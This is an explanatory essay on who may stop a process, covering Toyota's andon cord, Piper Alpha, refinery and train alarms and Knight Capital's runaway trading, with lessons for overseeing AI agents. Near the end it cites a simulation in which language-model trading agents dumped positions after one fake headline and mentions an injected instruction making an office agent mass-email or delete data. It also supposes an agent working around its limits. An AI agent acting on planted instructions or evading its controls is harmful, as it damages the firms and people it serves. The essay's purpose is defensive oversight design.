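3. The leader has until the line reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job. This is usually between 5 and 30 seconds away.
4. If the leader and the worker solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
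5. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position.

The cord is optional. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), an early Toyota system seems to have used a call button, and the light turned from yellow to red if the team could not recover before the stopping point. At a Toyota plant in Japan, Graban later found call buttons on rolling tool carts in some areas and cords in others, and both brought a team leader (Lean Blog, 2014).

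According to Toyota's booklet, pulling the cord did not stop the line immediately. Willis, who writes about software operations, gives the popular version, in which it did, though he is right that nobody had to ask permission. An immediate stop is also hard to believe given the number of pulls, which a 2007 BBC report put at about 2,000 a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. If each pull had stopped a line for just one minute, the stops would have totaled more than 33 hours a week.

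One pull of the cord does not stop the whole factory. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line is divided into segments with small stocks of cars between them, worth no more than about 10 minutes of work in total. When one segment stops, the next can keep working from this stock. The cord therefore stops only one segment if the team solves the problem before the stock runs out.

Waiting for the fixed position gives the leader time and also lets the other workers finish what they are doing, so nobody has to remember a half-tightened bolt after the restart. Restarting takes time too, because the workers must get back into step one after another, like cars moving off at a green light.

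Accounts differ slightly on who makes the final decision to stop the line. John Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983 to help train its American staff, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture* that the line stops only after the team leader decides to let it. In Toyota's booklet, the worker's pull is enough to stop the line at the next fixed position. The two accounts are compatible if the leader makes that decision by pulling the cord a second time or leaving it alone. On that reading, the worker can trigger a stop alone, and the leader has a few seconds to cancel it.

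Under this arrangement, the line stops if the team leader is busy elsewhere, which is a useful default. If a company instead sends its alerts to a central reviewer who is busy, the suspect agent keeps running while the alert waits in the queue. Under Toyota's rule, the factory loses production when the response is slow, so its managers have a strong reason to keep enough leaders on hand. With central review, much of the harm from a slow response may fall on customers or suppliers, and managers may not notice it for weeks.

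### Fremont and NUMMI

The best-known American trial of the cord took place in Fremont, California, at a plant that General Motors (GM) had closed. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota. Under GM, quality staff had checked the cars after production, and the most important rule was never to stop the line, according to *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. Shook recalls that when GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation to do so.

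| | Fremont under GM | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked quality | A separate department, after production | Every worker, during production |
| Floor space for repairing faulty cars | 12% | 7% |
| Absenteeism | Often above 20% | About 2% |
| Quality compared with other GM plants | Among the worst | The best, within a year |

The floor space figures come from a 1989 account by Keller, which *Faster Better Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* cites, and the last two rows come from Shook. Floor space is an indirect measure of defects, but a plant that sends fewer faulty cars for repair needs less space.

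The cord was one of many changes. Toyota also brought new managers, precise instructions for each job, and at least two weeks of training in Japan for every supervisor. Shook emphasises that NUMMI succeeded with the same workers, including the old troublemakers. But NUMMI spent an average of 35 hours with each applicant, whereas Fremont had sometimes recruited temporary staff from the bar across the street. Careful selection may account for part of the improvement. The comparison is good evidence for Toyota's system as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the cord.

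### Why workers pulled the cord, or left it alone

In 1995 Shook watched a worker at another American car plant, near Detroit, fit the wrong part. By the time the man noticed, the car had left his station. He had no rope to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line at once and brought a supervisor, probably an angry one. He did nothing. The button did what popular accounts claim Toyota's cord does. That was far too drastic for a single wrong part, so the worker could not reasonably use the only stop he had.

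Even when the cord is within easy reach, pulling it draws attention to the worker. Graban writes that a pull lights a lamp with the station's number on it and brings a supervisor over, while a defect the worker ignores turns up later, somewhere else, with nobody's name attached. On a visit described in Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), he learned that Toyota's workers should pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem. Toyota tried to make pulling easier through its leaders' response. Willis writes that team leaders thanked the worker every time, even for a mistaken pull, much as officers on an aircraft carrier accept a sailor's mistaken halt to flight operations.

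Shook's first-hand account describes less gentle treatment. The trainers at Toyota's Takaoka plant looked for causes rather than someone to blame, but they called people out "loud and clear" for repeating the same mistake. Workers could therefore report a problem safely but could still face some criticism for causing it.

Willis also retells a story from Mike Rother's book *Toyota Kata* about a plant where pulls of the stop cord fell from 1,000 to 700 a shift. The chief executive called a meeting because he thought the workers were either letting defects through or failing to use the plant's full capacity to solve problems. The anecdote is second-hand, but the reasoning is sound. A drop in pulls can mean that there are fewer faults or that workers are reporting fewer of them, and a manager has to check the finished cars to know which.

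Ford's experience shows how easily a company can copy the equipment without getting the same result. According to the BBC report, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Georgetown but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Differences in size or product could hardly account for a thousandfold gap. The report attributed it to "the legacy of generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers" (quoted in Lean Blog, 2007).

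Liker later told Graban a more complicated story. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created team leaders who were free to respond when workers pulled the cord. Then its finance department told the plant that it would compare the results with those of a sister plant without such leaders, and that the plant might lose the role if the results didn't justify it. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed and that the approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

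Team leaders, like a second reviewer at a central desk, need spare time, which makes them an easy target for cost cutting. Suppose one leader serves six workers, each worker pulls the cord four times in an eight-hour shift, and each call takes a minute. The calls fill 24 of the leader's 480 minutes, so only about one pull in 20 comes while the leader is busy. If the leader served 30 workers, the calls would fill 120 minutes, and about one pull in four would come while the leader was busy. The line would stop more often, and managers might blame the workers or the cord.

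Graban has also seen a hospital install a "stop the line" system for patient safety that sent reports to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. A nurse who reports a danger and gets no answer has little reason to report the next one. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce such a system until they have a stable process and enough people to respond.

### How well the factory fits AI agents

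Some writers on AI have adopted these ideas. In *IndustryWeek*, the consultant Katie Anderson argues that teams should be able to "pull the andon cord" on flawed outputs from machines as well as people. She does not explain who would respond or what would stop.

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* applies Deming's criticism to AI developers. They test finished models for dangerous behaviour and filter the outputs, but the essay argues that they should instead change the conditions that produce the failures. It argues that inspection is harder for AI than for a factory product because a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, testers can try only a tiny fraction of what those people will ask, and even the developers may be unable to see what caused a bad output. These are good reasons to expect inspectors to miss faults, but the proposed remedy is the writer's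 own product, and the essay offers no test results for it. A commenter replied that mature high-risk industries usually combine careful design with monitoring and later oversight. That approach is also more practical for a company that buys its model, since it can change the harness and the checks around the model but usually not the model itself.

An assembly line also has a fixed pace. At NUMMI each job took about a minute, so a team leader knew how long there was to respond. An AI agent may take many actions in a minute, so its designers have to create a fixed position for stopping. For the invoice agent, a good position would be after it has entered the invoice in the accounts and before it instructs the bank, when the records would be complete and the money would still be in the account. The two-hour hold gives the clerk time to respond, but the payment goes out at the end unless someone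 has cancelled it. Under a rule closer to Toyota's, the clerk's first objection would freeze the payment until someone had resolved the doubt.

Many assembly faults are also easy for workers to notice, because they are doing the job themselves and can feel that a bolt won't turn. A duplicate payment looks like any other, and the clerk sees only what the agent has already done, as a final inspector would. Toyoda's loom, which stopped when a thread broke, may be the better model. The harness can similarly halt a payment if the same invoice number already appears in the accounts. But a payment reminder with a new reference number would pass that check, so someone would still need to notice it.

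A control chart could help the clerk decide when a run of errors deserves attention. With 100 payments a day and the usual 1% error rate, the upper limit is

1 + 3 × √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4 errors a day

The clerk would get a false alarm about once every 54 days. If the error rate rose to 1.5%, the chart would take about 16 days on average to show it, assuming the clerk found every error. These figures also depend on the work staying the same. A lathe can turn identical rods all day, but the agent may read simple bills on Monday and complicated customs documents at the end of the month. A rise in errors may only mean that the documents have become harder. The clerk could keep a separate chart for each type of document, but each would cover fewer payments and take longer to reveal a fault.

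## Oil platforms, refineries and trains: who may stop when stopping is dangerous

Toyota could let every assembly worker trigger a stop partly because a stationary car is harmless. A refinery that shuts down in the wrong order can release gas, and a train that stops in a tunnel can trap passengers beside a live rail. Industries with this problem usually let many people raise an alarm but far fewer order a stop. That division protects against rash stops, but it can leave a dangerous process running while the people who could stop it wait for information or permission.

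### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea and a junction for pipelines from neighbouring platforms. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, exploded. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the blast threw the men in the control room to the floor and ruptured a pipe that fed into the main oil line. The fire killed 167 men.

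The table combines pipeline data from Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, with rupture times from the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal.

| Pipeline | Length | Contents | Gas line burst at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil to the Flotta terminal | 127 miles | 70,000 tonnes | – |
| Gas from the Tartan platform | 11.5 miles | 450 tonnes | 22:20 |
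| Gas to the MCP-01 compression platform | 33.5 miles | 1,280 tonnes | 22:50 |
| Gas to and from the Claymore platform | 21.5 miles | 260 tonnes | 23:20 |

Tartan and Claymore also sent oil into the line to Flotta, and both kept sending it after the first explosion. According to Lloyd's Market Association (2025), their oil ran out of the broken pipe on Piper, flooded one floor and spilled to the floor below, where it burned in a large pool and heated the gas lines. Claymore stopped sending oil 55 minutes after that explosion. By then two of the three gas lines had burst.

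An earlier stop would have removed only some of the fuel. moonmetrix, a blog with an engineering account of the disaster, concludes that the neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the gas lines in time, but that shutting off the oil would probably have helped. The quantities make this plausible. The Tartan line already held 450 tonnes of gas, whatever Tartan's crew did next. It released about three tonnes a second at first, and at that rate would have emptied in two and a half minutes. But the oil was feeding the fire that heated the pipe, so the crews had about 20 minutes in which stopping the oil might have prevented the first gas line from bursting.

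The position of the valves mattered too. Sylvester-Evans records an emergency shutdown valve on each pipeline, close to the chamber where crews inserted cleaning devices. Lloyd's Market Association notes that the gas risers, the sections that climb from the seabed to the platform, had no shut-off valves. Both accounts can be true if the valves sat at the platform end of each pipe. There, a valve can keep gas out of the platform's equipment, but it can't hold back the gas in the pipeline if the pipe breaks on the seaward side.

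### Why the neighbours did not stop sooner

According to moonmetrix, the first explosions cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns on Claymore and Tartan. Other accounts give a commercial motive. A teaching case from Road Safety Education Victoria states that company pressure to maintain production kept the crews from shutting down. *Piper Alpha oil installation fire and explosion*, from the training vendor Book My Course, says only that "it is said" the cost of a shutdown was part of the reason.

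These retellings are not findings of the public inquiry under Lord Cullen, which the government set up a week after the fire. Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, contains the minister's statement on the day he published the inquiry's report. To learn when each crew knew of the fire, or what each manager believed he was allowed to do, a reader needs the testimony in that report rather than a training text that assigns the managers a motive.

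Under the formal arrangement, the operator of each connected platform controlled that platform's production and shutdown, and Piper's manager had no direct control over them, according to BTW Media. A fire on Piper could therefore depend on a decision made 20 miles away. Texaco operated Tartan, but Occidental operated both Claymore and Piper, so separate ownership can't be the whole explanation.

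The two explanations call for different remedies. If the managers held back because of the cost, they needed to know that nobody would punish them for a mistaken shutdown. If they held back because they could not reach Piper, they needed a rule for what to do when a neighbouring platform stopped responding. Railways had such a rule by 1898. Perez writes that crews on London's Metropolitan Railway clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn approaching trains. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

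The equivalent on a platform would be to shut off the oil whenever a connected platform reports an explosion or drops out of contact. Any radio fault could then cause a mistaken stop. Waiting five minutes while the crew tried other channels would avoid some of those stops, and would still have left 15 minutes before the Tartan line burst.

### Stop work and ultimate work authority

US federal rules for offshore oil and gas, which regulators strengthened in 2013 after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, give everyone on a facility stop work authority. Anyone who sees an imminent danger of death or serious harm may halt the work causing it, or refuse to do it, without fear of reprisal. The person in charge of that work must then make sure it stops in a safe and orderly way.

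One person holds ultimate work authority, and everyone on the facility must always know who that is. This person decides when halted work is safe to resume, and in an emergency may take whatever action they judge most effective. A deckhand can therefore stop a crane lift without asking anyone, but can't restart it.

The rules also require one person to have authority over all facilities that are attached to each other or work close together on the same operation. This requirement is aimed at a drilling rig alongside a platform, and would not clearly cover two platforms that share a pipeline but stand 20 miles apart, as Piper and Claymore did.

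Stop work authority suits jobs such as lifting, welding or opening a pipe, where stopping is usually the safest thing to do. It is less suited to halting the flow of oil and gas through the whole facility, which can itself be dangerous.

### Bringing a plant to a safe state

Perez explains that a running refinery or chemical plant contains heat, pressure and reactive material, which an abrupt halt may release. Suppose a reactor produces heat and pumps circulate water to cool it. Cutting all the power stops the pumps, but the chemicals already inside keep reacting. The temperature rises, which raises the pressure, and the vessel may burst. It is safer to close the valve that feeds in fresh chemicals, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then lower the pressure and switch off the pumps.

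Engineers write such sequences in advance and build several layers of protection around them:

1. An alarm sounds and an operator tries to correct the problem.
2. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, an automatic safety system acts on its own. Its sensors pass the reading to a controller, which moves the shutdown valves in the planned order.
3. If the pressure still rises, relief valves let some of the material out in a controlled way.
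4. Physical barriers contain what escapes.

In a common design, losing power or signal also drives the process to its safe state. A broken cable then stops the plant unnecessarily instead of leaving it unprotected, which is better only if the automatic stop is itself safe. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

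A well-designed shutdown sequence lets an operator stop a plant on much weaker evidence than an abrupt stop would require. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault would do $100 million of damage and an orderly shutdown costs $1 million in lost output. By the rule p > C/(C + H), the operator should shut down if the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. Now suppose the only available stop is an abrupt one, with a 2% chance of causing a release that costs $500 million. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of stopping and raises the threshold to 11%. The abrupt stop may still be the better choice if the orderly sequence takes hours and the fault does its damage in minutes.

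Automatic systems act only on what their designers chose to measure, and alarms help only if operators understand them. In 2014 a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Perez cites the federal investigation, which found that high-pressure alarms had sounded but that the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

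A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The firefighters were right to shut down the burning locomotive, but doing so also cut off the air supply to the brakes holding the train.

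The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "safe state", for the condition in which a high-risk AI system should come to a halt. An AI agent holds no pressure, but Perez points out that it leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. For the invoice agent, this would mean first refusing new invoices, then freezing unsent payments, then checking with the bank which of the others went through, and finally shutting down the harness. If someone switches off the server between a payment and the entry that records it, a restarted agent may pay the same invoice again. But if an agent is actively working around its limits, it is better to withdraw the bank key first, even if that leaves some records untidy.

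### Who may shut down a refinery

US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", people trained in the sequence. Other employees have a narrower right, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. This right lets a maintenance worker who hears a pipe hissing walk away, but not shut down the unit, which keeps running with everyone else nearby.

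California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its standard, in force since October 2017, applies only to petroleum refineries. Perez explains that employers must guarantee that any employee who sees a hazard in the process may recommend shutting down part or all of it, and that the qualified operator running the unit may order the shutdown.

California's rule combines the maintenance worker's knowledge of the hiss with the operator's knowledge of what will happen if the unit stops now, without requiring either to learn the other's job. It also gives the final decision to someone at the unit, so the operator doesn't have to persuade a manager who is thinking about the month's output. An operator with formal authority may still feel pressure to keep up output, and a regulation can do little about that beyond making clear whose decision it is.

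The recommendation may be most valuable when the operators have settled on the wrong explanation. The control room at La Porte had an ordinary explanation for the high pressure and no obvious reason to doubt it. At Three Mile Island, someone who had just arrived worked out what the original crew had missed. A right to recommend gives such a person a recognised way to raise the problem, though the operator can still refuse.

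### The passenger alarm and Holland Park

Perez explains that the effect of a passenger alarm on a modern train depends on where the train is. Pulling the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. The London Underground's 1992 Central Line trains continue to the next station automatically unless part of the train is still at a platform.

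*Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how a faulty motor filled part of a crowded train with smoke on 25 August 2013. Staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell. The line controllers, who were changing shifts, then had 73 seconds to tell the driver to wait at Holland Park, but did not. The train started to leave, a passenger pulled the alarm, and the brakes stopped the train after about five metres, with the front of the first car in the tunnel.

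Those five metres meant that the driver had to investigate before opening the doors, because passengers leaving the part of the train in the tunnel might step out beside the live rail. If the whole train had been in the platform, he would have had to open the doors first. He called the car over the intercom and misheard shouts of "fire" as "fight". Then he left the cab to look, without his handheld radio. The controllers saw on their cameras that passengers were climbing out and tried repeatedly to call him, but got no answer.

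Passengers pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes. The alarm in the cab sounded again each time someone pulled one in another car. The driver had been trained only on single alarms and thought the first was repeating itself. He also thought his intercom message had reached the whole train, but the system could connect him to only one car at a time, and most passengers heard nothing. After 100 seconds, the first passenger climbed out between two cars. About 13 people, including children, got out this way before the driver opened the doors, just under four minutes after the train stopped. Nobody reported an injury.

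The passengers were at almost no risk from fire, and the smoke seems to have ended once the train stopped. The greater danger was falling between the cars onto the track. RAIB found that fear spread because passengers perceived "little or no response" to the alarms, could not open the doors and saw no staff on the platform. The stop had worked within seconds, but nothing showed the passengers that someone was dealing with the problem.

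RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*, London Underground carried out the review and proposed no further action. The company also used the incident in staff training for several years. In May 2023 smoke again entered a departing train, this time at Clapham Common, and an alarm stopped it with two cars in the tunnel and the doors closed. According to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), about 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves out.

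### Raising an alarm, recommending and ordering

These industries divide the power to stop according to how much someone must know to use it safely.

| Right | Who holds it | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | A train passenger between stations | Anyone can report a danger, and a false alarm need not stop anything | The harm continues until someone responds |
| Recommend a stop | Any California refinery employee | Local evidence reaches a person who knows how to stop safely | Another conversation, and a possible refusal |
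| Order a stop | The operator in charge of a refinery unit | Nobody has to wait for approval | The holder needs training, and a mistaken order can be dangerous |

Even the weakest of these rights can be misused. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate that, but it would be far worse if every pull stopped a train in a tunnel.

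The clerk could safely have the right to freeze one of the invoice agent's payments, since that resembles stopping a crane lift. Stopping the agent halfway through a batch is closer to a refinery shutdown, so the clerk might instead recommend it to someone who knows which payments are in progress. The clerk should at least see that a named person has received the recommendation. Otherwise the clerk may improvise, as the passengers did, perhaps by unplugging the server. The company can also have the harness begin the orderly shutdown if nobody answers within ten minutes.

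## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the layered kill switch

Ten minutes is far too long to wait for someone's answer in automated trading. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. Firms that trade at this speed need limits that take effect automatically, and regulators also expect several parties outside the trading desk to be able to intervene.

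### How one server kept trading

Knight sent customers' orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how SMARS failed. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

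In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders after filling the parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let them through.

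Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

### The emails before the market opened

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. At about 8:01 that morning, SMARS received some orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30.

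Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording can't have helped, since a message that an abandoned function is disabled sounds reassuring to anyone who doesn't know the code is still there. But the emails mentioned SMARS on the morning of a major change to it, and someone with a duty to investigate them would have had almost an hour and a half to find the server the technician had missed.

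### Where the 45 minutes went

When the market opened, senior staff saw many positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an unfilled order. They knew something was wrong but could not quickly tell what, because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring program raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also showed positions without their limits, so anyone watching had to remember that this account had a limit of $2 million.

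Knight then relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag triggered it there too. Undoing the latest change is a normal first response to a software fault, but here it spread the fault from one server to all eight.

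Deciding almost certainly took the longest of the four parts of stop time. The SEC's order does not time each part, but staff noticed the positions around the opening, and the technology team was soon changing code on the servers. The search for an explanation caused the delay, and nobody disconnected SMARS while it went on. The senior staff could see the positions, and the technicians could change the servers, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

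Such guidance could have been simple, because nobody needed to understand Power Peg to disconnect SMARS. Suppose a ten-minute pause would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business (C), an invented figure, and averted losses of $10 million a minute, or $100 million in total (H). By the rule p > C/(C + H), the pause was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault (p) exceeded about 1%. Positions far above a $2 million limit indicated a much higher chance than that.

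An automatic limit would have needed no human decision that morning. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed $2 million within the first second. A $2 million limit might have interrupted ordinary business, since the account had other uses, but a $50 million limit would still have stopped SMARS after about 20 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $3 million. When harm grows this quickly, a firm can set a limit high enough to cause few mistaken stops and still avoid most of the damage.

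Knight already used this kind of control in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, another desk had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Layers around the trading desk

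Trading algorithms now operate under several layers of control. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on how institutions adapt to AI, describes oversight at different speeds, from circuit breakers that act in milliseconds to daily risk reviews and quarterly changes to the rules. The table, based mainly on EU rules, lists the layers that can act during an incident.

| Layer | What it covers | What it can stop |
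|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | The price, size, number and total value of orders | An order before it leaves, or a strategy that repeats too often |
| Trader or desk | The trader's own algorithms | Those algorithms |
| The firm's risk staff | Algorithms across the firm | Any algorithm, or the firm's open orders |
| Broker that gives a client access to the exchange | Each client's orders | One client's orders, or its access |
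| Clearing firm, which settles trades for its clients | Each client's total position | Growth beyond a set limit, for example by demanding collateral |
| Exchange | A member's orders on that exchange | The member's open orders there |
| Trading halt | Price movements in a stock or the whole market | Trading by everyone in what it covers |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the trader and the risk staff to monitor the same algorithms in real time, and the risk staff may not report to the trader. Both watch because the trader knows what the strategy is supposed to do, while the risk staff have less reason to hope that a losing strategy will recover. Compliance staff must also have direct access to the firm's kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does.

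The same regulation requires an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average pace, SMARS would have made more than 7,000 trades in that time. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites Aldridge and Krawciw's argument that risk monitoring should work at the same speed as the trading it governs. Only the automatic limits can react quickly enough to the fastest faults. People still need to set those limits, notice slower faults, and decide when trading may start again.

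### Who controls the limits

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block several kinds of order:

- orders that would take the firm or a customer over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with an erroneous price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period
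- orders that appear to be duplicates.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer who wants to keep trading can't simply raise the limit. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight had a control on prices, but it did not cover the 212 orders, and the fault was in their quantity, not their price. The firm settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

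EU rules apply the same principle when a firm lets clients trade through its connection. The firm must check every client order and must be the only party able to change the limits. The firm must also limit repeated executions by its own algorithms. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system disables it until a designated member of staff switches it back on, so restarting takes more authority than stopping, as on an offshore platform.

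ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns traders that an order is close to a limit, and they may override it. Traders may not override a hard block or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. If the firm still wants to send a blocked order, the regulation allows an exception for that trade alone, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This lets the firm correct a mistaken block without letting a trader remove the limit.

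ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, because limits on each child order alone will not catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Knight's system failed in almost exactly this way. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but their practices differed and were "not always robust".

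### A cancelled order and a completed trade

The EU regulation also requires kill functionality, meaning that a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them, though the firm does not need a single button. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a manual for trading software, shows a page that cancels open orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm once the user confirms.

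If the firm's own systems have failed, the exchange can act for it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to cancel a member's open orders when the member asks and can't cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

All these powers concern orders that have not yet traded. A firm can withdraw an open order until someone accepts it, but a completed trade involves another party, who may already have relied on it. The same EU rules let an exchange cancel completed trades if its own systems malfunction, which would not cover a fault at a firm like Knight. By the time Knight's staff were looking at the positions, the shares had already changed hands. A kill switch could have prevented more trades, but Knight still had to deal with the positions it already had, at whatever prices the market offered.

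Cancelling open orders can create a new risk. Suppose a firm has bought $10 million of shares and has orders waiting to sell $10 million of a fund that follows the same market. The sale is a hedge, meant to offset any fall in the shares. If a kill switch cancels the sell orders and the market then falls by 2%, the firm loses $200,000 that the hedge would have covered. EU rules therefore require a policy on when to use the kill function, a way to shut down an algorithm without disorderly trading, and other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. Those arrangements should not depend on the faulty program, since Knight could hardly have relied on SMARS to sell the right number of shares when it was not keeping track of how many it had bought.

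A stop also affects customers who had nothing to do with the fault. Knight handled orders for large brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and was involved in about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. SMARS accounted for about 1% or slightly more, so disconnecting it would have interrupted roughly a tenth as much trading as cutting off the whole firm. Knight's technicians were better placed to disconnect only SMARS than an exchange, which could see Knight's orders but not the faulty server that produced them.

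### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AI agents can also repeat one mistake many times before anyone reacts, and some now trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

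Wang and Saxena then tested three models, and each sold its entire position after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never triggered in 300 runs with the headline, but automatic freezes and hard loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. These results come from a simulation, and commercial products may have controls that the academic designs lack. The results still support placing limits in the harness, where a misled model can't block or delay them.

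Trading orders are easier to count than the output of most other work, including most of what an office agent produces. Each order consists of a few standard fields, such as the stock, quantity and price, so a program can add up thousands of them without interpreting anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, warns that one malicious instruction could make an office agent send mass emails, delete data or misuse credentials. A limit of 50 emails an hour would contain the mass mailing but would not stop a single email that sends a confidential contract to the wrong person.

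Trading firms also send their orders to a limited number of exchanges, which must keep their own means of cancelling them. An office agent, by contrast, may act through dozens of unrelated services. If it sends someone a contract, the company can revoke the agent's credentials, but the recipient has no duty to delete the contract. If the agent depends on an outside supplier, the company may not be able to stop it without the supplier's help. ESMA's guidance for trading firms is useful here because it says that a firm must be able to suspend an algorithm without its supplier's consent.

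The invoice agent is closer to a trading system than most office agents are, because every payment has an amount and a recipient. ESMA's check on child orders would suit it well. The harness would total the agent's payments against a purchase order and block any payment that takes the total above the agreed price. If the agent has already paid $8,000 on an $8,000 order, the harness would block payment of a reminder for the same amount, even under a new reference number. The clerk would still have to watch bills without a purchase order, such as electricity.

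## Robotaxis: cars that ask a remote centre for help

Robotaxi companies leave the driving to software in the car and keep staff at remote centres to answer its requests for help. Unlike a trading system, the software has no running total to check when the car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have gone out. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to send requests at once that staff answered late, and cars stood waiting in the streets.

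### Who drives and who advises

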